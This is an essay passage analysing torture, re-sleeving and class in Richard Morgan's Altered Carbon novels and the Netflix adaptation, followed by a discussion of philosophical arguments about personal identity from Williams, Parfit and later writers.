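Morgan does not present the campaign as justice. In his interview with Penguin Random House, he calls it "a vendetta of unrelieved savagery", doubts whether Kovacs is still quite sane and says that this is Kovacs "at his most frightening". Kovacs seems ready to give it up by the end of the novel, but for much of the trilogy's last volume he does to others what readers pitied him for suffering in the first. Being tortured taught him how to do it and did not make him less willing. He needs neither a clinic nor much money, because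 blood sports are already common entertainment in this world and he only has to supply the stacks.

### Who benefits when bodies are replaceable

The technology makes many kinds of harm cheaper for the people who inflict them. The state can hold a prisoner for two centuries without running a conventional prison. Kawahara can threaten a woman on another planet without guarding her, and a rich killer can treat a victim's body as an expense. In *Broken Angels*, a corporation revives dead soldiers for the salvage expedition and sends them to a site so radioactive that it slowly kills their new bodies. Their employer treats this as a project cost, but the soldiers still go through radiation sickness.

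A new body does not make pain and terror any less bad while they last, nor does it restore the lost years of a marriage or a childhood. Some deaths also remain final. Fifty years before the story, Miriam Bancroft attacked Leila Begin, a pregnant woman who had been the mistress of Miriam's husband, Laurens, and Begin lost the baby. An unborn child has no stack, so the baby could not be restored. Laurens paid everyone off, and Miriam was never punished.

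Morgan told Penguin Random House that in this future death stops being "the great leveller" and becomes something the wealthy can avoid. Bancroft, for example, can buy his return in a clone of his own body within days. People who can't pay have to be useful to someone who can. Bancroft leases Kovacs because he needs a detective, and Kovacs later joins the Wedge mostly because it re-sleeves its dead. Those who are neither rich nor useful stay in storage, unless an enemy has a reason to wake them.

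At the end of the first novel, Kovacs gives Elizabeth Elliott's family almost all of the money he earned from Bancroft, the man her father had threatened to kill, so that they can buy her a body and get her out of storage. Her mother can hardly believe it, and Kovacs explains that he wanted "something clean to come from all of this".

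## What the Netflix series changed

Laeta Kalogridis, who created the Netflix series, centred its fourth episode, "Force of Evil", on the virtual interrogation. By then the series has already changed the Envoys from soldiers of the Protectorate into rebels whom the Protectorate wiped out 250 years earlier, and made Kovacs, played by Joel Kinnaman, the last of them. In the first novel he knows Quellcrist Falconer only from her writings, but in the series she led the rebels, trained him and became his lover.

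### "Force of Evil"

As in the novel, the captors at the Wei Clinic mistake Kovacs for Ryker. His torturer is Dimi, a copy of the assassin Dimitri Kadmin. Kovacs's hotel has killed the other copy, and Dimi wants to know who hired Ryker to murder his "brother". Bleeding Cool's *Altered Carbon Season 1, Episode 4 Recap* explains that the two copies share no memories from after they separated. Dimi therefore doesn't remember the killing and has to use torture to find out what happened.

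Metawitches' *Altered Carbon Season 1 Episode 4* (2018) describes the session scene by scene. Kovacs appears in a run-down room, still looking like Ryker but with slower reactions, no combat conditioning and weakened bones. Two technicians, Al and Miles, watch a chart of his injuries and pain, and when Dimi asks for a chain, they make one appear. Dimi beats Kovacs with it, uses pliers on him and shoots him in the head. The technicians restart the program, and Dimi sets him on fire. After another restart, Dimi burns off Kovacs's legs with a blowtorch.

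In the episode, Kovacs clearly dies before each restart, unlike in some accounts of the novel. He also keeps his memories, since Dimi continues with the same questions and Kovacs with the same deception.

Time compression seems to play no part in the series' torture scene. The technicians complain that Kovacs will make them work late on a holiday, and the manager, Phillips, interrupts the session at closing time. If the machine had been running at full speed, Dimi could have finished well before then. Rather than speed up the session, Phillips offers him a harsher program, which left its last victim psychotic. In it, Dimi puts live lizards into Kovacs's body.

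Flashbacks show Falconer preparing her recruits for virtual torture. She tells them that no conditioning is enough and that everyone eventually breaks or goes insane, but she also teaches them to change a simulation by concentrating. In training, Kovacs deletes his chains and then his guards. At the clinic, he breaks his straps, pulls the heart out of his simulated chest and offers it to a hallucination of Falconer. His real heart stops, and he wakes as the technicians rush to save him.

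Kovacs still has to persuade his captors to release him. In the novel he frightens them by saying he is an Envoy, but in the series the Envoys are long gone, so he claims to be an officer of CTAC, the Protectorate's elite force, in which he once served. He asks the technicians whether Ryker could stop his own heart or had ever left Earth. According to TV Tropes, he also points out that the room in the simulation came from his memories of Harlan's World. He promises to spare whoever frees him, then kills about fifty people, including the technicians.

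This bluff has more evidence behind it than the one in the novel, but the escape tests Morgan's premise less well because a prisoner with enough willpower can overrule the operators, who in the novel control everything except what the prisoner says. The trick also requires a living body with a heart to stop, so it wouldn't work for Sarah if Kawahara ran her mind on a machine, as she threatens to do in the novel.

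Another flashback gives Kovacs a history as a torturer. Falconer tells the recruits about her friend Iphigenia Deme, a rebel whom CTAC killed "a hundred" times in virtual. Deme offered to confess in person to the most senior officers, then set off explosives hidden in her body and killed seventeen of them. Kovacs was on the team that had interrogated her, and survived because his rank was too low for the meeting. In the novels, he tortures the priests years after his own ordeal.

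### Whose body is hurt

Before production began, Kalogridis told Morgan that she would change the interrogation and the role of Lizzie Elliot. She explained the first change to Gizmodo Australia. As she reads the novel, the captors choose a woman's body because it feels more and lasts longer. She didn't object to this on the page, and neither Netflix nor the production company asked her to drop it. But readers of the novel are always in Kovacs's mind, and she told Refinery29 that they don't think of him as having become a woman. Viewers would see an actress in pain, which Kalogridis thought would be "torture porn".

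Viewers can recognize a character in an unlikely body. In the same episode, Ortega loads her dead grandmother into a tattooed male prisoner for the Day of the Dead, and the family dinner works only because viewers accept that this is the grandmother. They could presumably also have accepted that a woman on the table was Kovacs. But they would still have spent much of an hour watching a man mutilate a woman, and this part of Kalogridis's objection holds however well they understood the plot.

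Her other reason is that whoever suffers the torture "has to be the person who gets up and does the killing", because otherwise a woman's body takes all the pain and a man takes revenge. By the story's own rules this is a mistake, since the same mind would go through both. Kalogridis expects viewers to identify the victim by the body they saw hurt. If she is right, people who accept Morgan's premise while following a plot may abandon it when they feel pity or anger.

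Gizmodo Australia reports that some readers support the original scene because it takes Kovacs out of his comfort zone while the narration keeps him recognizable as the victim. The scene also shows, as the episode mostly does not, that captors who can choose a prisoner's body can choose its sex, and with it the kinds of pain and humiliation they inflict. Other readers find the scene sexist because Morgan debases a woman's body and spares the man's body they have been following.

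The series keeps Kovacs male during the torture but still includes a mutilated woman. Alice, the counterpart of the novel's Louise, lies naked about six metres from his table while machines cut her up for her organs. In the novel, Kovacs finds the dissection when he returns for revenge, but in the episode it goes on behind him throughout the torture. Metawitches comments wryly that violence against Kovacs apparently has to come with violence against a woman.

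The Daily Dot's *The future is still sexist in Netflix’s cyberpunk thriller ‘Altered Carbon’* (2018) extends the complaint to the whole season. Its reviewer found that almost every episode shows a naked woman being murdered, injured or put on display, and concluded that the series exploits the women viewers are meant to pity. Fantasy Literature's review of the first season notes that all the sex workers on screen are women.

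Kalogridis answered such criticism in Salandra's interview *‘Altered Carbon’ Women Promise ‘Equal Opportunity’ Violence, Nudity*, saying that the violence was "equal opportunity" and that the worst of it fell on a white man, whose legs were repeatedly burned off. This is true of the worst single scene, but her critics were objecting to how often the series hurts women and how it uses their injuries. Kovacs survives to take revenge, while the series uses Alice's body mainly to give him another motive.

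### Lizzie Elliot's treatment

Lizzie Elliot is a better answer to the critics. In an interview with Nichols, in *Carbon Trading*, Kalogridis called Lizzie her "avenging angel". In the novel, Elizabeth Elliott is in storage and feels nothing. In the series, her father Vernon keeps her mind running in virtual reality because he believes this is best for her.

According to Altered Carbon Wiki's *Lizzie Elliot*, a fan-written biography, Lizzie became pregnant by Laurens Bancroft and went to his house to tell him. She found Miriam, who beat her nearly to death and ended the pregnancy. A fixer then had Lizzie tortured in virtual until she went insane, to make sure she never talked. The wiki infers that this happened at the Wei Clinic and that Lizzie was the earlier victim of the program Phillips offers Dimi.

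The torture did no physical damage to Lizzie's stack, and a new sleeve would not have helped because her mind would still have been terrified. Vernon's care does not help her either, because in his simulation she keeps reliving what happened. Putting her in storage would at least have stopped that. Vernon can't afford a body for his daughter and may find it unbearable to switch her off, but keeping her conscious prolongs her suffering.

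Kovacs recruits Vernon as his backup, and in return Poe, the artificial intelligence that runs Kovacs's hotel, takes over Lizzie's treatment. Metawitches' *Altered Carbon Season 1 Episode 6* (2018) describes one session. Poe has changed the colours of the simulated room, and Lizzie has begun to talk, though only about monsters in the dark. Poe invites her to hit him, since he feels no physical pain. She knocks him across the room and smiles. Vernon, who dislikes seeing his daughter learn to fight, enters the simulation uninvited. Lizzie screams that she called for him and he never came, and Poe throws him out.

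Poe has much the same powers over Lizzie as the clinic had. He designs the room, decides who may enter and, according to the wiki, alters the speed of time so that she has long enough to recover. But he uses these powers to let Lizzie, who is frightened, practise violence without hurting anyone, since he cannot feel pain. She is in no state to consent at first, so she depends entirely on his good intentions.

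An operator with a backup from before the attack could have restored Lizzie at once, without the trauma, but the Elliots are probably too poor for this. Restoring her would also have erased her memory of the attack, just as Bancroft has no memory of his missing two days. That memory lets her identify Miriam as her attacker at the end of the season, and the police arrest Miriam.

Lizzie Elliot recovers most of her reason before she has a body, which suggests that the treatment matters more than the sleeve. Poe then sends her mind into a synthetic body aboard Reileen Kawahara's airborne brothel, where she kills a guard and a customer and rescues her parents. This follows Kalogridis's rule that the person tortured should do the killing, and here that person is a woman. LitReactor's *Book vs. Television* (2018) counts the Elliots' larger role among the improvements on the novel.

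It is less clear whether Lizzie is well. The wiki describes her as kind and selfless before the torture and as cold and combative afterwards. The change could be lasting damage from the torture or a result of Poe's therapy, which consisted largely of training with knives and handguns. Her recovery is not evidence that Poe's method would help a real patient, because the scriptwriters decide whether it works.

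### Ortega's loop and the younger Kovacs

In the last episode of the first season, Ortega is tortured in a simulation without any injury to her body. She is a prisoner of Reileen Kawahara, who is Kovacs's sister in the series, and Reileen's assassin Leung has murdered Ortega's family. In the simulation, as Metawitches' *Altered Carbon Season 1 Episode 10* describes it, Ortega climbs the stairs to her brother's apartment and finds him dead on the floor. She reaches for a gun she doesn't have, picks up a candlestick and follows the sound of shots to the boys' room, where both children are dead. According to The Game of Nerds (2018), Leung admits that he recorded the killings to torture her with them.

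Leung also wipes her memory before each repetition, a decision that Den of Geek's *Altered Carbon Episode 10 Review* finds puzzling. It makes sense if he wants her to feel the shock of discovery every time. If she remembered the previous round, she would still grieve, but she would already know what was in the boys' room. Without those memories, though, she can't learn that cooperating would make it stop, so the method suits punishment better than interrogation.

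Reileen also uses virtual to create demand for real killings. According to TV Tropes, her customers must first kill prostitutes in simulations until they become addicted to the feeling, and those who keep coming back will pay anything to do it in reality.

In the second season, Kovacs's former commander, Carrera, extracts Kovacs's memories of people he loved. Carrera then drugs him and sends him into an arena against fighters who appear to be Ortega, Reileen and Vernon. The staff of the Wei Clinic evidently have no way to extract memories like this.

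Carrera also starts up an old recording of Kovacs, much as the Harlan family does in *Woken Furies*. This younger Kovacs "hadn't yet found Quell," as The A.V. Club puts it, and still wants to be the Protectorate's best soldier. Carrera tells him that the older Kovacs is to blame for Reileen's death. The younger Kovacs has missed centuries, and at first he has only his captor's word for what happened in them. He begins to doubt Carrera's version after he talks to the older Kovacs.

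### Money or immortality

Nussbaum argues that the series settles for the simplest reading of Morgan's idea, that the rich live forever while everyone else dies. In her view, its message is "immortality is bad" when it should be "capitalism is bad". Her main example is the murder of Ortega's family, which she thinks happens only so that Ortega can learn to respect their religious objection to re-sleeving. One way to test her argument is to ask whether the harm in a scene would remain if everyone could get new bodies and medical care for free.

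In the sixth episode, Kovacs brings Ortega, who is bleeding heavily, to a hospital. The nurse scans her hand, finds that she can't pay for the treatment she needs and tells her to wait, although she may die waiting. But Kovacs is spending Bancroft's money, and after he spits on the scanner to prove his credit, the staff rush her into surgery and offer a choice of artificial arms. Apart from the arms, the scene could take place in a hospital today. LitReactor mentions two similar cases: a seven-year-old girl re-sleeved as an old woman, and a married couple who fight to the death because Bancroft has promised them new bodies.

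Ortega's family supports Nussbaum's reading. Reileen has them killed because Ortega destroyed her clones, and free bodies would not bring them back because they refuse re-sleeving on principle. Ortega's grandmother had given up that belief and enjoys her evening in the prisoner's body, but she asks Ortega not to wake her again because she sees death as part of life. Falconer is stronger evidence. In the series, she invented the stack, and her rebels want to end re-sleeving for everyone. In the novel, Kovacs quotes her attacking powerful people for what they do to the powerless.

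The contrast with the novel is less sharp than Nussbaum suggests. Gizmodo Australia's report from the set quotes a speech from the book in which Ortega says that people who live long enough start to think they are God. Not everyone connected with the series blamed long life alone. Kristin Lehman, who plays Miriam, told Den of Geek that she had thought about "the corruption that great wealth brings", while James Purefoy, who plays Bancroft, talked about what happens to a man with no deadlines. Fantasy Literature's reviewer thought the story made it very clear that capitalism and imperialism had taken over the stack and used it to devalue life. Nussbaum seems right about the remedy the rebels propose, but many of the injuries on screen come from a lack of money.

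Neither diagnosis fully accounts for the Wei Clinic. It is a business, with a payroll, sensitivity training and a closing time, and according to TV Tropes it will torture the enemies of anyone who can pay. But free bodies would not have satisfied Dimi, who wants revenge and a name. Ending re-sleeving would not have protected Kovacs either, because the clinic can put a living person's mind into a simulation even if that person is still in the body they were born with.

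## What Morgan intended and how critics read him

Critics disagree over whether money or immortality is to blame for the cruelty in the series. Morgan, however, started with karma. He told Bullock (2002), in *From The Vault*, that the idea for the novel came from arguing about it with a Buddhist.

### The argument about karma

The Buddhist said that whatever people suffer in this life results from something bad they did in an earlier one. Morgan thought this sounded fair until he considered that nobody remembers their earlier lives. If you can't remember a life, he reasoned, then effectively another person lived it. Nobody should be punished for another person's crimes, so a world governed by karma punishes the innocent.

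Morgan wanted to build a crime story around this injustice. Since he isn't religious, he needed a technological form of reincarnation. He took one from older science fiction, and mentions Robert Sheckley and an episode of the original *Star Trek* as precedents. He had the basic ideas by 1993 at the latest, but he invented the Meths much later, on the spur of the moment, to give the Bancrofts a believable background.

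The argument depends on the claim that someone who has forgotten a life did not live it, which philosophers dispute. A man who runs someone over while blind drunk may remember nothing the next morning, but most people would still hold him responsible. A Buddhist could also reply that karma is a chain of causes, like the one from drinking to a hangover, with no judge handing out punishments. Suffering for a forgotten life would then be bad luck rather than injustice.

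Bancroft is the hardest case for Morgan's reasoning. The man who wakes in the clone cannot remember killing the prostitute, so by the karma argument another person killed her and it would be unfair to punish him. But the earlier Bancroft arranged the forgetting, so an argument meant to protect people from undeserved punishment protects Bancroft from punishment he deserves. If forgetting is enough to make a new and innocent person, any murderer can become one by shooting himself and being restored from an earlier backup.

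Kovacs's situation in Ryker's body is closer to Morgan's original grievance. Uusi-Seppälä points out that the sleeve's history and relationships soon become part of the plot, and in some accounts the clinic's interrogators take their prisoner for Ryker. In the Buddhist's version a soul carries its guilt into a new body, whereas Kovacs inherits the enemies of the body he is given, though he had no part in making them.

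The torture differs from the suffering in Morgan's karma argument because Kovacs remembers everything, so he can't complain that he is suffering for a stranger's life. Morgan's argument is also about who deserves to suffer, while the clinic's staff want information and don't care what Kovacs deserves.

The argument also does not imply that forgotten pain is harmless. In *Mors Dei, Vita Mea*, Fernández Menicucci (2021) compares the Netflix series with HBO's *Westworld*, in which visitors to an amusement park rape and kill lifelike robots. The staff then repair them and erase their memories. One of the park's creators believes that all is well as long as the robots cannot remember. Fernández Menicucci calls this self-deception, because the suffering is still real, "albeit silenced".

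### Violence that should sicken

Some readers complained that passages in *Altered Carbon* had sickened them. Morgan told Bullock that violence should be sickening, and that a writer who includes it has to do it justice. He dismisses gunfights that leave neat red holes and interrogations in which people "get slapped about a bit and then rescued". At the Wei Clinic, the interrogators torture Kovacs and nobody comes to rescue him.

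Morgan also wants readers to face their own mixed feelings. He says we like to see villains brought down, but we like it less when someone shows us what that does to flesh and blood. Kovacs's return to the clinic seems designed to make readers face this. A reader who has just read about his torture will probably want revenge, and then has to watch him kill everyone he meets, whatever part they played.

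Morgan claims that such violent heroes discourage audiences from identifying with them, but this is doubtful. *Takeshi Kovacs*, Carrasco-Carrasco's chapter on the male body in the series, reports his claim and quotes an objection from the critic Adam Edwards, that these heroes often succeed because of their violence. Kovacs's violence does get results, and some of what Morgan says about writing him supports Edwards. Asked whether having a near-psychopath as his main character was difficult or therapeutic, Morgan chose therapeutic. He had taught English to foreign students for fourteen years and had to be kind to some he would rather have hit. In *Richard K. Morgan*, an interview with Adams (2004), he describes Kovacs as "an avatar of all the dark, suppressed urges to do violence" that he could not give in to at work. If Morgan found Kovacs a relief, readers may also enjoy his violence rather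 than be put off by it.

Morgan refused to excuse Kovacs. An early film script gave Kovacs a sick daughter and had him do bad things only to pay for her operation. In Locus' *Richard K. Morgan* (2004), Morgan calls this a "disfiguring scar of morality". He was writing *Woken Furies* at the time, and he describes most of that book as Kovacs moving from a fixation with vengeance to a slightly more constructive outlook.

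Adams suggested to Morgan that Kovacs has a moral loophole, because most of his victims can come back and he can kill freely without doing permanent damage. Yet Kovacs chooses to inflict Real Death on several enemies. Morgan replied, without addressing the loophole, that the Protectorate warped Kovacs into a weapon and then lost control of him, and that Kovacs sees anyone he isn't fond of as part of the landscape, "to be trimmed or bulldozed as required". Talking to Penguin Random House, Morgan added an earlier cause, the violence that Kovacs's father inflicted on Kovacs's mother and sisters.

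On this account, Kovacs's callousness comes from a brutal childhood and an army that removes its soldiers' inhibitions, rather than from replaceable bodies, and he could have turned out much the same in a world without stacks. The technology changes what he can do to people more than his willingness to do it. For example, it lets him put the priests' stacks into fighting animals.

### What the author's word can settle

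Morgan does not seem to blame inequality for everything that goes wrong in this future, although he remarks that death stops being "the great leveller". In the same interview he says he sees nothing intrinsically wrong with capitalism, which he compares to fire because it is very useful provided that somebody pays for extinguishers and a fire brigade. He also doubts that sharing everything would end conflict, since "there will still be reasons to envy and to hate and to fight". So he would probably agree with Nussbaum about much of what is wrong in Bay City, but he would not expect free replacement bodies to end torture.

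The interviews are good evidence of what Morgan set out to do. They are weaker evidence of where the book came from, because he was recalling an idea at least nine years old and gives more than one source for it. He told *Locus* that *Blade Runner* was one of the major inspirations. This is compatible with his account of the argument about karma, since the film could have inspired the setting and the argument could have inspired the crime. The interviews cannot show that the karma argument is sound or that readers are sickened where he meant them to be.

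Morgan claims no special authority over the novel's meaning. When Bullock asked about its message, Morgan said he personally saw in it Kovacs's conclusion that society is, and always will be, a structure by which an elite exploits the majority. He added that another reader might think Kovacs a burnt-out pessimist who doesn't know what he is talking about.

### Law, class and bodies for sale

Several academic critics write about the series, and their claims don't always apply to the novel. Humann (2021), in *The Embodiment of Law*, examines what happens to legal personhood when the very rich try on bodies and throw them away. Humann compares the series with Mur Lafferty's *Six Wakes* (2017), a novel that works out the legal position of clones in detail, and argues that the rich in *Altered Carbon* force a new definition of the person while making the police and the courts serve their whims.

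The novel supports this by tying its law to the stack. But it is unclear which law the Wei Clinic breaks when it tortures Kovacs in virtual, because his body is unmarked and his stack is intact. A legal system that classifies crimes by what happens to the body and the stack has no obvious category for an injury that consists entirely of experience.

In *‘Nothing is what it seems’*, Empey (2021) starts from class and reads the stack as a new version of Cartesian dualism, René Descartes's view that mind and body are separate. Empey argues that this separation helps to keep capitalism going because it alienates workers from themselves. Once flesh and identity can both be transferred, neither truly belongs to the person any longer. In the novel, for example, a stranger wears Irene Elliott's body while she is in storage.

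*Broken Angels* takes the idea further by putting minds on sale as well. At a warehouse called the Soul Market, dealers move dead soldiers' stacks with cargo loaders and sell them by weight. Kovacs and his partners buy ten kilograms and put only seven of the minds into bodies. The rest count as wastage, which buyers allow for. A buyer could do to a soldier what the clinic did to Kovacs, and the soldier has no say in who buys the stack.

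Carrasco-Carrasco applies a similar argument to Kovacs's own body in the series. His muscles look like those of a 1980s action hero, but they give him no power, because other people pay for them and decide what they are for. Characters call him "a hired gun" and "an expensive toy". Carrasco-Carrasco reads the torture in the fourth episode and the later arena fights as turning his pain into a spectacle. The only spectators in the clinic are two technicians who want to go home, so this reading fits the arenas better, where an audience pays to watch.

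The chapter also cites Sara Martín's complaint that Morgan exposes how power works but gives his heroes no resistance to join. Kovacs can kill the staff of one clinic, but the market that supplied it carries on. In the series, Kalogridis's rebels provide that resistance, though they are long dead by the time Bancroft hires Kovacs.

### Can a mind leave its body behind?

Critics mainly disagree about how much of a person the stack holds. Some think it holds everything that matters, so a mind can leave any body behind. Others think pain, habit and desire keep tying the mind to a body, so something of the person changes or dies with every new sleeve.

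The series strongly supports the idea of a portable mind. In its first episode Falconer tells viewers that "your body is not who you are". Fernández Menicucci observes that love in the series survives any change of body. Ortega recognizes her grandmother in the body of a tattooed prisoner, Elliot's bond with his wife is as strong as ever when she returns in another body, and Falconer, who has lost her memory, is still drawn to Kovacs in a sleeve she has never seen. Fernández Menicucci concludes that in the series "what matters is not the sleeve but the stack". In *Westworld*, by contrast, when engineers put copies of a dead businessman's mind into artificial bodies, each copy goes mad on realizing what it is.

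By contrast, Fernández Menicucci finds that bodies in the novel seem to have a "residual consciousness" of their own. Kovacs and Ortega want each other because their bodies do, and Kovacs reflects more than once that most of the psyche is in the body. Fernández Menicucci also points out that neither Morgan nor Kalogridis explains what the brain in an organic sleeve does once somebody else's stack takes over, or why the two never come into conflict. Ryker's craving for cigarettes may be the closest the novel comes to an answer.

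Two other critics draw on literary history. According to Uusi-Seppälä's summary, a 2006 article by John Schwetman traces the influence of Romanticism on the kind of self found in cyberpunk, the branch of science fiction about computers and outlaws to which the novel partly belongs. Like a Romantic hero, Kovacs is solitary, at odds with society and recognizably himself on every planet, which supports the view that the self is a mind that can move between bodies. Paweł Frelik argues in a 2010 essay, subtitled *The Return of the Human*, that the trilogy departs from earlier cyberpunk mainly in its treatment of the body and of politics. Carrasco-Carrasco quotes Frelik's observation that Kovacs insists on his independence but keeps choosing to stand up for others. One example is his gift to the Elliotts, which pays for a body.

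Wiggins's master's thesis, *Posthumanist Artificer* (2005), makes the fullest case for the body's importance. In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), which set the pattern for cyberpunk, the body is "meat" and hackers long to escape from it into cyberspace. Morgan's characters, by contrast, dread being without a body. Wiggins quotes one of Kovacs's enemies asking what became of the voice that promised altered carbon would "free us from the cells of our flesh". Kovacs says that even someone who expects to be re-sleeved with most of their mind intact must face the fact that "the person you are at that moment is going to die". Trepp, whom Kovacs burned, later tells him that the woman in the cruiser is dead, adding, "That wasn't me. So, no hard feelings."

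Wiggins infers that a new body makes a new self, and finds this hopeful because people who can change bodies can create their own identities as "posthumanist artificers". But very few characters in the novel can choose a body freely and for a purpose. The Meths and the interrogators at the Wei Clinic come closest to Wiggins's artificer.

### The body on the interrogation table

One of Wiggins's main examples comes from that clinic. Kovacs finds himself in the body of a young woman and reports that "to be a woman was a sensory experience beyond the male". Wiggins reads this as cross-sleeving, through which Kovacs learns how much the body contributes to the self, and leaves out the torture. That omission matters if Kalogridis is right that the interrogators picked this body for what it could feel. When the program ends, Kovacs's sentence breaks off after "I was" and resumes a line later with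 "Not". Wiggins thinks the gap marks the end of one self and the start of another. But it could as easily represent a man losing consciousness, and the narrator is still "I" afterward.

If a new body made a new person, Kovacs would have little reason for revenge, since the injuries were done to a body that he no longer has and that never physically existed. He takes them personally because he remembers them. Trepp doesn't remember her death, and "that wasn't me" is what someone would say if they agreed with Morgan that a forgotten life belongs to somebody else. Both reactions fit the karma argument better than Wiggins's reading.

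The torture also shows how little a mind needs its own flesh to suffer. Sarah has no body, so Kawahara's threat against her would not involve even a living brain. The story therefore has to assume that a mind can feel pain without one. As far as the interrogation goes, defenders of the portable mind are right that a person doesn't need any particular body, or even a physical one.

The interrogators have to give Kovacs a body before they can hurt him. A stack on a shelf feels nothing, so to burn his feet they must simulate feet, with skin and nerves that respond to heat. Kovacs explains that most ordinary virtual systems reconstruct visitors from the self-image in their memory, so the body comes from the visitor's own mind. Fernández Menicucci finds the same reliance on the body in the second season, where believers who hope to give up their bodies for a digital paradise imagine it as a garden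 they will enjoy by looking, smelling and touching.

Some suffering might need less of a body. Ortega's torture in the series works through grief, and nobody injures her simulated body, though she still needs legs to climb the stairs and eyes to see the children. A captor could perhaps inflict dread or loneliness on a mind with no senses at all. Neither the novel's interrogation nor the series' versions of it show this, because in each the torturer first gives the prisoner a body.

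## Arguments about pain that is repeated, copied or erased

Kovacs attacks the Wei Clinic because he remembers what its staff did to him and assumes that he was the victim. Philosophers had been arguing for decades about whether someone in his position would be right. Several used torture as the test case, because a question about identity is hard to dismiss as merely verbal when the answer determines who gets hurt.

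### Whose pain is it?

In *The Self and the Future* (1970), the English philosopher Bernard Williams told one story in two ways and got opposite answers. In the first version, a machine swaps the information in the brains of two people, A and B, so the person with A's body now has B's memories and character, and vice versa. The experimenter will give one of these people $100,000 and torture the other. Before the swap, he asks A and B to choose, on purely selfish grounds, which body should get which treatment.

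Suppose A asks for the money to go to B's body, but the experimenter tortures that body instead. The person in it will remember making the choice and will complain that this is just what he wanted to avoid. Williams considers other combinations of choices, and the results of each make most sense if A and B have exchanged bodies. It therefore seems rational to identify with one's memories rather than with one's body.

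Re-sleeving depends on the same idea. Williams imagines a device that works like a stack, holding a man's information while surgeons repair or renew his brain. He thinks it would be exaggerated to insist that the man could not have his old memories afterwards.

In the second version, a captor tells a prisoner that he will torture him tomorrow. He adds that the prisoner will have forgotten the warning by then, but forgetting it won't prevent the torture. The prisoner will also have forgotten everything else and will instead have false memories that fit the life of another living person, which the captor will copy from that person's brain. Williams thinks the prisoner should be afraid at every stage, both of the torture and of going mad beforehand. Yet the captor has described only one half of the exchange in the first version.

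The fear rests on the principle that no psychological change rules out future pain unless, like unconsciousness, it prevents pain altogether. Pain hardly depends on character or belief, whereas some fears depend on what a person will be like at the time. For example, someone terrified of heights has less reason to dread a mountain top if they will be cured first.

Williams then lines up six cases, each ending in the torture of A's body:

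1. A loses all his memories.
2. His character changes as well.
3. He gets fictitious memories.
4. The new memories and character fit a real person, B.
5. They come from B's brain, and B stays as he was.
6. B gets A's memories and character in return.

Nearly everyone would agree that A should be afraid in the first case. The fifth and sixth cases differ only in what happens to B's body, so if A should be afraid in the fifth, he should also be afraid in the sixth, which is the exchange of bodies again.

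An obvious reply is that some of these cases are borderline. Williams answers that this doesn't help A, who can expect to be in pain or expect not to be, but can't expect pain that is neither his nor someone else's. He thinks it even worse to settle the matter by convention, because a frightened man can't do that the way lawyers can with property that has changed beyond recognition. Williams ends by tentatively suggesting that A should pass the pain to B's body, though he admits that this would be risky.

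The two versions give different characters in the novel reason to be afraid. When someone shoots at Ryker's sleeve while Kovacs is wearing it, the first version implies that Kovacs is in danger, and the second implies that Ryker should be afraid too. If an official had warned Ryker on the way to storage that his body would be hurt while another man's mind was in it, then by Williams's principle the other man's mind should not have reassured him. Kawahara's threat to torture Sarah in virtual is different because Sarah has no living brain. If a person goes where their brain goes, whoever suffered in that simulation would not be Sarah.

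Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the Self and the Future*, highlights Williams's claim that imagining the case from the inside suggests a person stays with their body, while imagining it from the outside suggests they go with their mind. Morgan's novel seems to have the reverse effect, since its first-person narration makes Kovacs's survival easy to accept. But Kovacs is looking back with his memories intact, whereas Williams's prisoner expects to lose his.

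### Why Parfit thinks identity is not what matters

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit retells Williams's second version with a surgeon who flips switches while the patient is in pain. One switch removes the patient's memories, another gives him Napoleon's, and a third gives him Napoleon's character. None of these changes seems likely to end the pain, and the patient might be suffering too much to notice them.

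Parfit then imagines a longer series of operations. In the first, scientists do nothing to him. In each later one, they replace slightly more of his cells with cells like those of Greta Garbo at the age of thirty. In the last, they destroy his brain and body and build a replica of Garbo out of new matter, and the person who wakes up is clearly not Parfit. So either replacing a few more cells ends his life at some point in the series, or "Will it be me?" has no answer in the middle cases. Parfit finds the second option easier to believe. He compares the question to asking how many grains of sand make a heap. Someone who knew which cells and which memories remained would know everything that had happened.

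This doesn't immediately help Williams's prisoner, who still wants to know whether he will be in pain. Parfit replies that the prisoner is asking the wrong question. He argues that what matters is relation R, his term for direct psychological links, such as memories and intentions, and overlapping chains of those links. He thinks the links can have any cause, so a recording could carry relation R as well as a brain could.

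His main argument is a case in which surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body and both patients wake up with his memories. They are two people, so they cannot both be him. But if only one half had survived the operation, he would have survived with it, and a second success can hardly amount to a death. Treating division as death, he writes, is "to confuse two with zero". He puts the point as a formula:

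PI = R + U

PI is personal identity, and U is uniqueness, meaning that relation R holds with only one future person. Whether U holds can depend on events far away. Suppose a machine destroys Parfit on Earth and builds a replica of him on Mars. If identity requires uniqueness, the replica is Parfit until technicians near Jupiter wake a second replica. Parfit then ceases to exist, although nobody on Mars notices a difference. Parfit concludes that U cannot matter much, so nearly all of identity's importance must come from R.

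A prisoner whose captors are about to record his mind should therefore dread what they will do to the restored mind about as much as he would dread it happening to himself, whether they plan to restore one copy or ten. This changes after the recording. Parfit agrees that when a person and a replica both exist, it matters which of them will feel a pain. A prisoner who is still in his cell while his captors torture a copy they made that morning has escaped the pain that the copy feels.

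Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, tries to calculate how much a mind in state a should care about a mind in state b. The weight, ignoring constant factors, is

w(b|a) ≈ 2^(−K(b|a))

where K(b|a) is the length in bits of the shortest program that can produce b from a. Each extra bit of difference halves the weight, so an exact copy gets close to the maximum and a stranger gets very little. The formula conflicts with Williams's principle about pain. A captor who scrambled a prisoner's memories before torturing him would give him less reason to worry, by this measure, and Williams thinks he would have just as much.

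### Can anyone copy a conscious mind?

The argument so far assumes that a restored mind is conscious and has some claim to be the same person as the old one. Animalists, who hold that a person is a living animal, reject the second assumption. Hermida (2023), in *Thought experiments, sentience, and animalism*, defends a version in which the animal must be at least minimally sentient, and argues that even a brain transplant would not separate a person from their animal. A recording is further removed from the animal than a brain is, so on this view the commandos in the prologue killed Kovacs permanently, and the rest of the trilogy follows other people who remember being him.

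Others accept that a person could survive if surgeons replaced their neurons one at a time with artificial ones, but think that scanning a brain, destroying it and building a new one from the scan would only make a copy. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that these views are inconsistent. If the surgeons work faster and faster, they eventually replace all the neurons at once, and the result matches what the scan would have produced, atom for atom. If neither the speed nor the route makes a difference, both procedures preserve the person or neither does. The argument works against people who think gradual replacement preserves the person, but an animalist can accept it and conclude that both procedures are fatal.

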